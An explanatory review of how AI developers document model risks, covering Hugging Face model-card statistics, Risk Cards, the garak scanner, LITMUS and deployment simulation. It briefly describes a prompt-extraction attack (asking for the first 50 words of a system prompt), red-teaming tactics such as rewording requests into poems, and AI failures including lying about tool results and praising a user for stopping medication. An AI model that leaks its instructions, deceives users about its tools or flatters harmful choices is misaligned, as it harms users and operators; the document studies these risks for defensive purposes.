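Developers have far more evidence than outsiders because they can examine how people use their products. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025) reviews how much of this evidence developers share. Pratt and Tanjaya wrote it for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups that helped to found the AI Incident Database. The report recommends four practices.

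| Practice | What Pratt and Tanjaya found |
|---|---|
| Share data on use, for example by country, sector and task | Little sharing by developers, though Anthropic offered an early example; outsiders supplied much of the rest through surveys and collections of chats |
| Support and publish research on effects on society, such as jobs and energy use | Universities and campaign groups led this work; model cards contained some figures, such as computing power |
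| Report incidents and violations of usage policies | Developers watched for abuse and had settled procedures for security faults, but seldom published summaries |
| Share feedback from users | Most had forms or addresses for feedback, but they seldom summarised what they received or explained how they responded |

In three of the four rows, developers were already collecting at least some of the information but kept most of it private. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in distress, published after the review, are an exception. They show how much a company can learn from its own traffic.

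Pratt and Tanjaya identify five obstacles to documentation after deployment. Organisations have not agreed on who should document what, so each can say the job belongs to another. The data is scattered among developers, deployers and users, and contracts and privacy rules limit what they can exchange. Companies also have reasons not to disclose problems, since doing so may reveal trade secrets or lead to lawsuits. There is little infrastructure for pooling reports. Finally, the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, cannot directly see how people use it.

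At least two of these obstacles remain. Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* in October that there are still no standards for AI incidents, and that open models make incidents hard for developers to observe. Pratt and Tanjaya had wanted governments to have blueprints for national incident monitoring by March 2026.

Privacy is the obstacle developers can best address by technical means. Anthropic's early example relied partly on a tool called Clio, which uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts can study descriptions of the groups without reading individual chats. A company could publish these descriptions even if it could never publish the chats themselves.

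This kind of analysis is better suited to common uses than to rare harms. Careful analysts hide very small groups because they might identify someone. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and the tool hides any group of fewer than 50. A sample of one million conversations would contain about ten cases, and none would appear in the results. The analyst would need about five million conversations before the group was likely to reach 50, and the tool would still have to group the cases together. A developer can find rarer cases by searching for a particular harm, as OpenAI did for signs of psychosis and suicidal intent, but someone must first think to look for it.

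## Risk statements copied from one model card to another

Developers of open models often publish their model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people upload models for others to download. They can edit a card at any time, so they could add harms that users discover after release. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected the cards on the site in July 2024 and found that few of them described any risk. Most of the cards that described risks had the same text as another card.

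### Blank templates and repeated text

The site then held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had cards. Rao and colleagues searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. The last column gives each count as a share of all cards.

| Cards | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risk | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| With the template for that section left blank | 52,983 | 11.5% |
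| With at least one statement about a risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With risk text that differs from every other card's, counting each repeated text once | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. Most of these were the blank template, which is the same on every card. But the 9,668 cards with at least one risk statement also had at most 2,672 different texts among them, so at least 72% repeated another card's text. A developer may have good reason to reuse a text, for example when uploading one model in five sizes.

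To compare the statements, the researchers had to put them into a common form. They gave GPT-4o definitions and examples, then used it to identify whether each section discussed risks and to summarize each risk in a short phrase, such as "generates confusion". They adjusted their instructions to bring the output closer to human judgements, and reached 90% agreement on a sample of 50 cards. They then reviewed all the extracted risks. After software removed near-duplicates, 3,588 risks remained, and two of the researchers cut these by hand to the 2,863 in the published catalog.

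GPT-4o also sorted the risks into seven categories taken from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. It classified each risk three times, and a category counted only if it came up at least twice. The resulting categories matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and matched the existing human labels for 83% of the risks in the MIT collection.

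A later review of the whole catalog found fewer than 1% of the risks in the wrong category. This is hard to reconcile with the other two figures unless many risks fit more than one category, as Rao and colleagues argue. Reviewers may also accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves. The samples were also small, so 90% agreement on 50 cards is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 78% to 97%. None of this affects the counts of blank templates and exact duplicates, which don't depend on GPT-4o's output.

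### The change since 2022

Rao and colleagues ran the same analysis on 32,111 cards from October 2022, which other researchers had collected. The paper gives two different counts of the risk sections in that earlier set, 5,546 in its methods and 4,546 in its results.

| Measure | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with a risk section | 17.3% or 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Cards with at least one risk statement | 13.0% | 2.1% |
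| Different risk texts, as a share of all cards | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The discrepancy matters because Rao and colleagues report that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%, and with the lower count there was almost no fall. Checking the arithmetic does not show which count is right. The higher count, 5,546, matches the percentage in the methods, while the lower count, 4,546, matches the breakdown in the results, which lists 367 sections with no information about risk and 4,179 with some.

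The second row shows a much larger decline, which the paper does not emphasise. If the higher count is right, some of the extra 1,000 cards may also have contained risk statements, which would make the decline steeper. The blank template seems to be the main reason. In 2022 only a few hundred risk sections were empty by the count in the results, but by 2024 more than 54,000 were, so a risk heading had become a poor sign that the developer had written anything under it.

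### Developers' statements and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues then compared three sources: all 37,401 risk statements on the cards, including repeats; the 967 risks in the MIT collection, which represent researchers' concerns; and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. GPT-4o classified the incidents the same way as the statements.

| Category | Developers' statements | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
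|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of their statements, 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% of statements, 24% of incidents). Malicious use was the most underrepresented in the statements relative to its share of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Relevant statements were sometimes too vague to help. For example, one entry for a video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces", which could cover a deepfake scam but would not help a deployer prevent one.

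The 4% is a share of risk statements, not of developers. A card that lists nine kinds of bias and one kind of misuse counts nine times towards bias and once towards misuse. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) counted documents instead. It analysed 265 model documents that discussed ethics, most of them for widely downloaded models, and about 21% covered malicious use. Developers who write about ethics at all may therefore overlook misuse less often than Rao and colleagues' figure suggests.

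The incident figures are biased too, because they come from news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow change in working conditions. They also include every kind of AI. One of Rao and colleagues' examples is a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models, so neither the risk statements nor the incidents describe language models alone. The catalog also leaves out documents published elsewhere, such as OpenAI's system cards, although many news stories about AI concern ChatGPT.

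Errors in the automatic classification probably do not explain the gap for malicious use. Even if 17% of the labels on developers' statements were wrong, and all the mislabeled statements were actually about misuse, misuse would account for about 21% of the statements, still just below its 22% share of incidents.

### Later studies of Hugging Face cards

Rao and colleagues speculated that original risk text had become rarer because developers of derived models reuse the base model's section. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a larger study published the same month, points to another possibility. It examined 1.86 million models on the site, 67% of which had cards. On average, a model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

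Some developers may therefore drop the base model's warnings instead of copying them. Either habit would reduce the share of cards with original text, but dropping a warning is worse for readers, who then have to find the base model's card to learn about the risk. Neither team compared each derived model's risk section with its base model's, so it is unknown how often developers copy warnings and how often they drop them.

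Popular models seem to have better documentation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2.67 million public models on the site on 28 February 2026. Of the 18 popular cards they examined closely, 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. With so few cards, the true share among popular models could be from about 41% to 87%, but even the low end is well above the 14% that Rao and colleagues found across the whole site.

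Most uploads attract little interest. Wu and colleagues removed models with fewer than two likes, which reduced the number in their study from 967,002 to 66,909. So someone who downloads a model is likely to see a better card than the average upload has. But Wu and colleagues did not examine whether the risk text on popular cards was original, or whether anyone had tested the models for the risks described.

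### Why developers use evidence from other models

A copied risk statement can still be true, depending on how well evidence from another model applies to the new one. Gao and colleagues found many such statements. For example, the card for OPT-13B-Nerys-v2, a derived model, lists possible biases "based on known problems with NLP [natural language processing] technology".

Another 21 documents share the sentence "significant research has explored bias and fairness issues with language models", with references to two papers from 2021. Gao and colleagues had already removed near-identical documents, so the sentence is probably even more common. It would fit better in a Risk Card than on the card of a single model. The card for albert-base-v2, by contrast, includes code that demonstrates gender bias in that model's own output.

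A new model has no record of public use at release, so developers have to base any statement about how it will behave with the public on tests or on earlier models. The base model is the obvious source for a derived model, because further training starts from the base model's weights (the adjustable numbers in its neural network). Some of the cards that Gao and colleagues read attribute a model's bias to its base model.

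Better evidence exists once people start using a model, but the developer may not have it. Deployers hold the logs of conversations in their own applications, and the developer of a downloadable model may never learn who is running it. Deployers may not be measuring the right things either. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that deployers commonly track clicks, speed, return visits and completed tasks. These figures show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether it helps users check an answer.

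Testing every model separately would also take a lot of work. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 models derived from a single IBM model, Granite 3.1. At 300,000 test conversations per model, enough to catch most one-in-100,000 failures, the whole family would need about 44 million conversations. If a person needed one minute to check each conversation, a single model would take 5,000 hours, and someone who spent an afternoon adapting a model for a hobby project will not do that.

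Published research offers only limited help because much of it concerns a few famous models. An influential 2021 survey of the subject already showed this pattern.

### Observed and anticipated risks

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks of language models in general. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, marked each risk as "observed" if it had already appeared, or "anticipated" if further study was needed to show whether and how it would appear. The seven categories that Rao and colleagues used extend this work.

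| Area of risk | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards, such as privacy leaks | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environment | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

In some cases, "observed" meant that a language model had already harmed someone. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and a class-action lawsuit followed. But much of the evidence for the other observed risks came from laboratory tests of GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, three prominent models of the time, or from other kinds of system. A reader could easily assume that language models had already caused those harms too.

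The example of false medical information causing material harm is a GPT-3 chatbot that encouraged a fictitious patient's suicide when medical practitioners tested it. The evidence for the risk that a model leads users to act unethically is that GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions. The examples of language that excludes some groups include software for cropping images and recognising faces. These findings are good reasons for concern, but most of them show a hazard in one system, and none of these three examples shows that a language model harmed a user.

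The anticipated risks were good predictions. Weidinger and colleagues included fraud among them, and fraud, scams and manipulation later made up 15% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified, although Rao and colleagues' two examples of malicious use involve deepfake video, not text. Weidinger and colleagues also expected people to rely too much on chatbots that seem human, and illustrated this with an invented chatbot that tells an anxious user it is a qualified therapist. Four years later, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress.

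Weidinger and colleagues completed their survey in the summer of 2021. They called it a snapshot that would need updating and said it probably missed risks that would become apparent only with time. They also left out risks that depend on specific applications. Their subject was language models as a class, so it was reasonable to write about risks at that level. If a developer repeats the same risks on the card of a single model, without the labels or the date, readers cannot tell which risks had evidence behind them or how old that evidence was.

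### When the evidence carries over

Vishwarupe and colleagues express the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is what surrounds it (such as the system prompt, memory, search and tools), and C is the setting, including the users, their tasks and any human oversight. Evidence from one system applies to another if all three are the same, or if the differences do not affect the behaviour in question.

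The case for copying a risk statement is strongest when two systems share the same weights. It is nearly as strong when one model is a compressed copy of the other, although heavy compression can reduce quality. Of the 18 models derived directly from Granite 3.1, 13 are compressed copies. Shared training data gives weaker support, but two models trained separately on the same text will probably both do badly in a language that the text hardly contains.

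Further training weakens the inference that a copied risk statement still holds, sometimes in ways that a quick check would miss. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors but mostly kept their scores on broad knowledge and school mathematics. The uncertainty also grows with each generation, and the Granite family already spans five. If each round of further training has a 90% chance of leaving a given risk statement true, the chance that it stays true through four rounds is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

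A copied statement can overstate or understate a model's risks if the base model was tested with different safeguards. A new filter may remove a problem that the base model's card describes. Conversely, the base model's good test results may have depended on a filter in the developer's own product, and people who download only the weights do not get that filter.

A safeguard that works on one model may also fail on another. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout with four sets of surrounding instructions, ranging from those for a plain chatbot to those designed to help users verify answers. Coders who did not know which instructions a model had received scored 180 conversations from 0 to 2 for help with verification. The verification instructions raised Claude's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with every set of instructions, and Llama scored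 highest with the plain chatbot instructions.

The experiment was small, with 15 conversations for each combination of model and instructions. It measured help with checking answers, not harm to users. GPT-4o was also about two years old by then, so the result may partly show that newer models follow such instructions better. Still, the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is large, and a deployer who had tested the instructions only on Claude would have been wrong to expect the same benefit from GPT-4o.

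A new application can change the risks even if the model stays the same. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two medical systems that use identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it makes a recommendation. A test of the model alone cannot show which system is safer, and a risk statement based on that test would be the same for both.

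A warning about a kind of error, such as invented citations, is safer to copy than an error rate. A reassurance is riskier to copy than a warning, because a mistaken warning leads to an unnecessary test, while a mistaken reassurance means nobody looks for the fault until users encounter it. Developers can also check how reliable inferences from one model to another are, for instance by using conversations with an old model to forecast its successor's failures.

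### An example with a base model and a derived model

Suppose a developer releases a base model with three statements on its card: the model gives wrong answers to 8% of 200 questions about medicines, works less well in Spanish than in English, and refuses nearly all requests for dangerous instructions. A clinic trains the model further on its own friendly messages to patients, all in English. It then builds an application that searches approved leaflets before answering, and copies the three statements onto the new model's card.

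The statement about Spanish is probably still true, and the gap may have widened, because all the extra training was in English. The statement about refusals is doubtful, since further training can weaken a model's refusals and the clinic did nothing to preserve them. The friendly style may have increased the error rate, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, but the leaflets may reduce it.

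To separate these two effects, the clinic can first test the derived model on the same 200 questions without the leaflets. Suppose it gets the following results.

| | Derived model right | Derived model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 174 | 10 |
| Base model wrong | 2 | 14 |

The base model is wrong on 16 of the 200 questions (8%) and the derived model on 24 (12%). Both models answered the same questions, so their answers can be compared one by one. On 12 questions exactly one model was wrong, the derived model on 10 and the base model on 2. If the extra training had made no difference overall, either model would be equally likely to be the wrong one on each of the 12, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The extra training has probably made the model worse. Had the same error rates come from two unrelated sets of 200 questions, the difference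 would be only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

This test is still necessary even though the models share weights, but it can be smaller. Related models tend to fail on the same questions, so a fairly small set of questions can reveal a change that would otherwise take a much larger set to detect. The clinic could then repeat the test with the leaflets switched on to find the error rate of the whole application.

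The clinic could also replace the copied 8% with a more useful entry that names the base model and its version, gives both error rates and the date of the test, and states that nobody has retested the refusals. The entry would still not show how often patients ask about medicines or act on a wrong answer. To find that out, the clinic would need to use its own records from the application, which the developer of the base model does not have.

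## Risk Cards, which document a risk for many models

A general warning that many model cards repeat could instead appear once, in a shared document that those cards refer to. Derczynski and colleagues proposed such a document, the Risk Card, in 2023. Each Risk Card describes one risk, such as hate speech, for language models in general. To assess a particular application, people choose the Risk Cards that fit it, then try to make the model produce the harmful behavior that the cards describe.

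"Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards" argues that the existing tools were either too broad or too narrow. A taxonomy sorts the possible harms of language models into categories, but many of these harms arise only in certain settings, so it is a poor guide to a single application. A model card documents only one model, so people who test the next model may never see what the last testers learned. A Risk Card describes one risk in enough detail to test for it, and people can reuse it because it isn't tied to a particular model.

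### The fields of a card

A card has eight fields. The last column below summarises an example card, published by Derczynski and colleagues, on users who trick an application into revealing its system prompt.

| Field | Contents | Example: prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A short name for the risk | Prompt extraction |
| Description | A definition, with the applications where the risk occurs and the groups it affects | The model reveals proprietary information about its prompt or configuration |
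| Category | Codes from existing taxonomies | Inferring private information; information harms |
| Harm types | Pairs of an actor and a harm | Developer–social, developer–financial, provider–legal |
| References | Evidence of the harm, including any laws against the output | A blog post and a post on Twitter |
| Actions required for harm | What must happen before the output does damage | An outsider extracts the real prompt, recognises it and acts on it |
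| Sample prompt and output | A real exchange, where possible | A request for the first 50 words of the prompt, and the model's answer |
| Notes | Anything else, such as useful datasets | Blank |

The category codes come from Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 survey and from a review of harms led by Renee Shelby. If no category fits, the card should state that.

The "harm types" field pairs each harm with the people it affects. There are five kinds of actor:

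- model providers, who are responsible for the models they give others access to;
- developers, here meaning people who handle a model's output in their work and may store it on their machines;
- text consumers, who read the output, either directly or second-hand in something like a screenshot;
- publishers, who share the output;
- external groups, whom the output describes, perhaps without their knowledge.

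Five of the six kinds of harm come from Shelby's review. Derczynski and colleagues added legal harm.

| Harm | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotypes of a group, or erasure of its experience |
| Allocative | Unjust loss of resources or opportunities |
| Quality-of-service | A system that fails some groups more than others |
| Inter- and intra-personal | Damage to relations between people, including violations of privacy |
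| Social and societal | Effects of repeated use on society, such as misinformation |
| Legal | Output that is illegal to produce or own, or that leads to a breach of the law |

A fixed list of actors and harms should make a large collection of cards easy to search, but the published examples do not keep to the list. The card on prompt extraction lists a "financial" harm and the one on hate speech a "psychological" harm, neither of which is among the six types of harm. The hate speech card also has the code for stereotyping, but the accompanying text puts the card under demeaning social groups. A search for allocative harms would miss the financial one. These mistakes are easy to correct, but a public collection with many contributors would probably accumulate more.

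### A card for invented legal citations

The card below is an illustration, written for the fault that led to sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Invented legal citations |
| Description | The model presents a court decision that does not exist as real. This can happen in chatbots, legal research tools and search summaries. People without a lawyer are especially exposed. |
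| Category | W3.2, material harm from false information, for example in medicine or law; S5.1, information harms |
| Harm types | Publisher–legal: whoever signs the filing may face sanctions. Consumer–allocative: the judge and the opposing lawyers lose time searching for the case. External group–representational: judges appear as authors of fake opinions. |
| References | The sanctions order in *Mata*; Charlotin's list of court decisions; Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools |
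| Actions required for harm | A user asks for legal authority, does not look up the answer in a reliable database, and cites it in a filing or acts on it |
| Sample prompt and output | A request for cases that support a conclusion the user has already stated; the reply includes *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which does not exist |
| Notes | Checking that a case exists will not catch a false quotation, or a real case that does not support the claim |

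The required actions are the most useful entry here because they show where somebody could prevent the harm. A deployer could check every citation against a database before showing it, which would lower the risk even if the model still invented just as many cases.

The list of actors fits less well. Opposing lawyers count as consumers because they read the output in the filing. But a client who loses a case over a fake citation is harder to place, because the client may never have read or published the output and may not be mentioned in it.

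### How an assessment works

Suppose a company plans to offer tenants a chatbot that answers questions about housing law. The assessment procedure that Derczynski and colleagues recommend would go roughly as follows.

1. The assessors write down what the application does and who will use it. They record the exact model version and settings, and whether they will test it through the chat window or a programming interface.
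2. They select the cards that apply. Invented citations matter here, and so does information that is out of date or true only in another place. For a general-purpose model with no particular audience, assessors can use the whole set.
3. The company decides who will do the work. A housing lawyer can recognise a fake case, and tenants know how tenants ask questions. The assessors should describe their own backgrounds, limit how long they look at upsetting text, and be as independent of the company as possible.
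4. The assessors plan how to test each card and then probe the model by hand. They treat the sample prompt only as a starting point. They might reword it, repeat it, change the model's settings or put the question in a poem.
5. They write a report, and add new prompts or newly found risks to the public collection.

In the fourth step, the assessors also record the prompts that produced no fake case. Without them, a report would look the same for a chatbot that gave six fake cases in 200 replies and one that gave six in 20. As with other red-teaming, neither rate would show how often tenants receive a fake case.

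### Human and automated assessment

Derczynski and colleagues wanted people to do the probing and judging because they considered automated evaluation unreliable. Software that detects harmful text misses some of it and flags some harmless text, and its users often cannot tell how its makers defined a word like "toxic". It works best in languages with plenty of data, and it goes out of date. For example, some services marked the word "toot" as profane, which became a problem on Mastodon, a social network where users called their posts toots.

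"Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards" also argues that reading the output teaches assessors how a model fails. A team that looks only at scores doesn't learn this, and it may not notice when a test is out of date, because the software still produces a score.

Human assessors can disagree about the evidence for a risk. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM program that fills in risk cards automatically. Three experts checked 50 of its records, and any two of them agreed, on average, only 62% of the time about whether a piece of evidence was correctly labelled as supporting or contradicting a risk. A single assessor's verdict on a subtle risk may therefore depend as much on the assessor as on the model.

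Manual assessment also takes a lot of time, as Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge. Their survey of earlier research found 72 risks. If every risk had a card and two assessors each spent three hours on it, a full assessment would take 432 hours of work, or nearly 11 weeks for one person working full time. Each of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o could have made the previous results out of date.

Leon Derczynski, the lead author of the Risk Cards paper, also worked on garak (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), a free program that sends up to thousands of prompts to a model and scores the replies automatically. It can group its results by Risk Card. According to garak's documentation, eight of its tests link to cards in the public collection. These tests contain 27 prompts in total, and three of them, including the one for quack medicine, have only one prompt each.

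One of the eight shows why Derczynski and colleagues distrusted automated scoring. It checks whether a model encourages users to think of it as human, and garak's detector for this looks for first-person pronouns. A model asked how it likes its steak would fail by replying "I am a program and do not eat", although this is a good answer. Still, automated tests are easy to repeat after every update. It seems sensible to use software to rerun known prompts and have people look for failures that nobody has written a prompt for.

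### Which risks get a card

A card must contain a credible citation or a clear example of how the risk causes harm. Derczynski and colleagues were stricter for the starter set, their first collection of cards, and left out risks that the literature mentioned but did not substantiate. They had found many vague risks in earlier work, such as "toxicity". Requiring evidence keeps a collection short enough to use and gives assessors something definite to test.

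The drawback is that a harm nobody has documented may have no card. The survey came out in March 2023, before the lawyers in *Mata* admitted in May that the cases they had cited were fake. The 72 risks that Derczynski and colleagues list do not include invented citations. The closest are "speculation" and "outdated, false info", and neither would obviously prompt an assessor to check whether a court case exists.

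A card requires only a realistic scenario, so the rules would have allowed one for this risk anyway. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had already mentioned false information in law, and OpenAI's launch notice for ChatGPT had warned of wrong answers. The main obstacles were therefore the stricter rule for the starter set and the fact that nobody had proposed the scenario.

Some other failures were already on the list. One is "supporting altering medication", defined as suggesting or agreeing with a change to medication. Two years later, a user reported that ChatGPT had praised them for stopping their medication. Another is failing to respond properly to a user's intent to self-harm. A developer who worked through the list before April 2025 would have had a reason to test for both, but the list doesn't include behaviour that worsens over a long conversation.

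An automated search for evidence has the same problem with new hazards. LITMUS takes a proposed use and a possible risk, searches the web, and estimates whether the results support the claim that the risk applies. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that the search will find little support for a new hazard. LITMUS then gives the verdict "contradicting", as it does when the evidence is against the risk, so someone who reads only the verdict could mistake a lack of research for evidence that the risk doesn't apply.

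In one test, LITMUS recognised 196 of 200 risks taken from the AI Incident Database. All 200 had already led to recorded incidents, so the result does not show how well the program would recognise a harm that has not yet been seen. LITMUS also wrongly found a risk in 33 of 120 invented examples that contained none.

One of LITMUS's four misses involved Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business after its software predicted prices badly. LITMUS found papers on accurate price prediction and concluded that poor performance was not a risk.

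Derczynski and colleagues could have kept both observed and anticipated risks by labelling each card as one or the other, as Weidinger and colleagues had already done for their risks. A careful assessor could then include the anticipated risks, while somebody with little time could test the observed ones first.

### Leaving out the model's name

Derczynski and colleagues advise against identifying the model that produced a card's sample output. They used models from OpenAI, EleutherAI and Cohere to produce the starter set's samples, and they list these models without saying which one produced each sample. Their overview of the format conflicts with this advice by including "model details" in the field for the sample.

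The Risk Cards paper gives two main reasons for not naming the model that produced a sample. Models change quickly, so a sample soon stops being representative, and a reader might wrongly conclude that a named model still has the fault. Naming the model could also help people who want to misuse it, because they would know the prompt works on it. Anonymous samples still suit the purpose of the cards, which is to give assessors ideas for testing new models.

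But without the model's name and a date, readers cannot tell whether a sample comes from an obsolete model, and they cannot rerun the prompt to see whether the developer has fixed the fault. The rapid change of models is arguably a better reason to give the exact version than to omit it, because readers can then discount old evidence. Omitting the name also gives limited protection against misuse, since an attacker can try the prompt on several models in minutes and a card's references may identify the model anyway. On the illustrative card above, for example, the *Mata* order names ChatGPT.

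*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card, designed at the software company Red Hat. Each card has a changelog and covers one system, whereas a Risk Card covers one risk across many models. In the paper's invented example, users get dangerous advice from a health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the hazard a number, ASH-2025-0142, and records the fix under version 1.3 of the card. The public can see the hazard and the version, but the company shares the exact prompts only through trusted channels.

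This makes a fault much easier to trace, but another company's testers could not try the prompts. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also expect confusion at first, because no central body issues the numbers and different companies could create overlapping ones.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) argue in *RiskRAG* that Risk Cards are unsuitable for fully assessing one model, partly because the cards do not identify models and partly because a single model would need many of them. This objection is fair if readers have only the cards. But the assessment report is supposed to record the model's version and settings, and Derczynski and colleagues suggested that developers release model cards together with relevant Risk Cards. If developers published the assessment reports, readers could trace each finding to a version while the cards stayed general. The samples in the starter set have no such report.

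### Upkeep and use since 2023

A model card has an obvious person to update it, but a risk card doesn't, because nobody owns a risk such as hate speech or invented citations. Derczynski and colleagues therefore put their cards on GitHub, a code-sharing site where others could propose changes. They also waived their rights so that anyone could copy the cards. They warned that the collection would still need enough momentum to grow.

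The Risk Cards collection seems to have had little activity. Ecosyste.ms' *Language Model Risk Cards*, an index entry that copies details from GitHub, shows that as of March 2025 thirty people had bookmarked the collection and eight had made their own copies. The last change was on 27 May 2024, more than a year after the paper came out, and none followed in the next ten months.

The clearest sign that Risk Cards are in use is garak, a program that scans models. According to its package page, garak runs its active tests by default. Six of the eight tests based on Risk Cards are active, so people who scan a model with garak may use part of the framework without having heard of it.

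Two other sources show awareness of Risk Cards more than use, since neither is a completed assessment. Ai2's *24 Risk & Harms Evaluation Resources for Foundation Models* includes the cards in its list for model developers. A requirement from HITRUST, which certifies organisations' data security, cites a February 2024 checklist by the security non-profit OWASP that has a section on "Model cards and risk cards".

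Later formats also tie risks to a setting of use, though not always because of Risk Cards. Rao and colleagues credit the cards with stressing context, and their own program drafts a report on a named model that lists the risks of each use and ways to reduce them. In a study of 50 developers, 74% preferred such a report to an ordinary model card, but the researchers did not compare it with Risk Cards. Tirupathi and colleagues use the name "risk card" but do not cite the 2023 paper. Their cards give the evidence for and against a risk but have no fields for actors, required actions or a sample output.

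*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a card for the general public that covers the benefits and risks of one use of AI. In a study, 235 people wrote an email for or against a proposed system, using either the card or a full report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Unlike a Risk Card, the card also lists where readers can report a problem.

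Automation could help with upkeep. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that software generate most of a system card whenever a company builds a new version, so that model names, test results and known hazards stay current. This would work less well for a Risk Card, because somebody still has to learn that a harm has occurred and describe how it happened. The search program LITMUS can collect published evidence, but a language model without a search tool is a poor substitute. When Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 citations that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave to support its risk judgements, only a third had the title of a real paper or report.

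Derczynski and colleagues also could not settle who should carry out an assessment when several companies contribute to one application. They concluded only that careful documentation should accompany any model with many users or a risky application, such as mental health or law.

"Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards" also warns that people could treat the cards as a box-ticking exercise, since describing a risk does not reduce it. The company with the housing chatbot could complete every step, publish a report with six fake cases, and release the chatbot unchanged.

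## Forecasting a new model's failures from its predecessor's conversations

A developer about to replace a model usually has many real conversations with the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI could use such conversations to predict how often the new model would misbehave. A copied warning or a Risk Card describes what kind of failure to expect. Deployment simulation, as this method is called, also predicts how often each kind will occur, and the developer can check that rate after release.

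### How the simulation works

Suppose someone spent ten messages planning a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asked what the trip would cost in euros. The researchers keep the conversation up to that question, delete GPT-5.2's answer, and have the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a new one. They do this for a very large number of conversations and count the bad replies.

The full procedure has five steps. Y is the model already in use, and X is the one awaiting release.

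1. The team picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which makes a "prefix", and discards what followed.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for a grader, which is another language model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader flags in a category is the forecast.
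5. If the developer releases X, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the results.

Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the share of model X's replies to prefixes from model Y's conversations that fall into a given category, and r(X) for the share once people are using X. They use r(X→Y) to estimate r(X). If graders flag 20 of 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The error is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast, so this forecast would have a 1.5-fold error if the true rate were either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

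The simulation stops after one reply because nobody knows what the user would have written next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### The test on four GPT-5 models

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies had built on the models, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

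The team tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, help with self-harm, and replies that reinforce delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the answers already existed. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 are better evidence because it registered them publicly before looking at the results.

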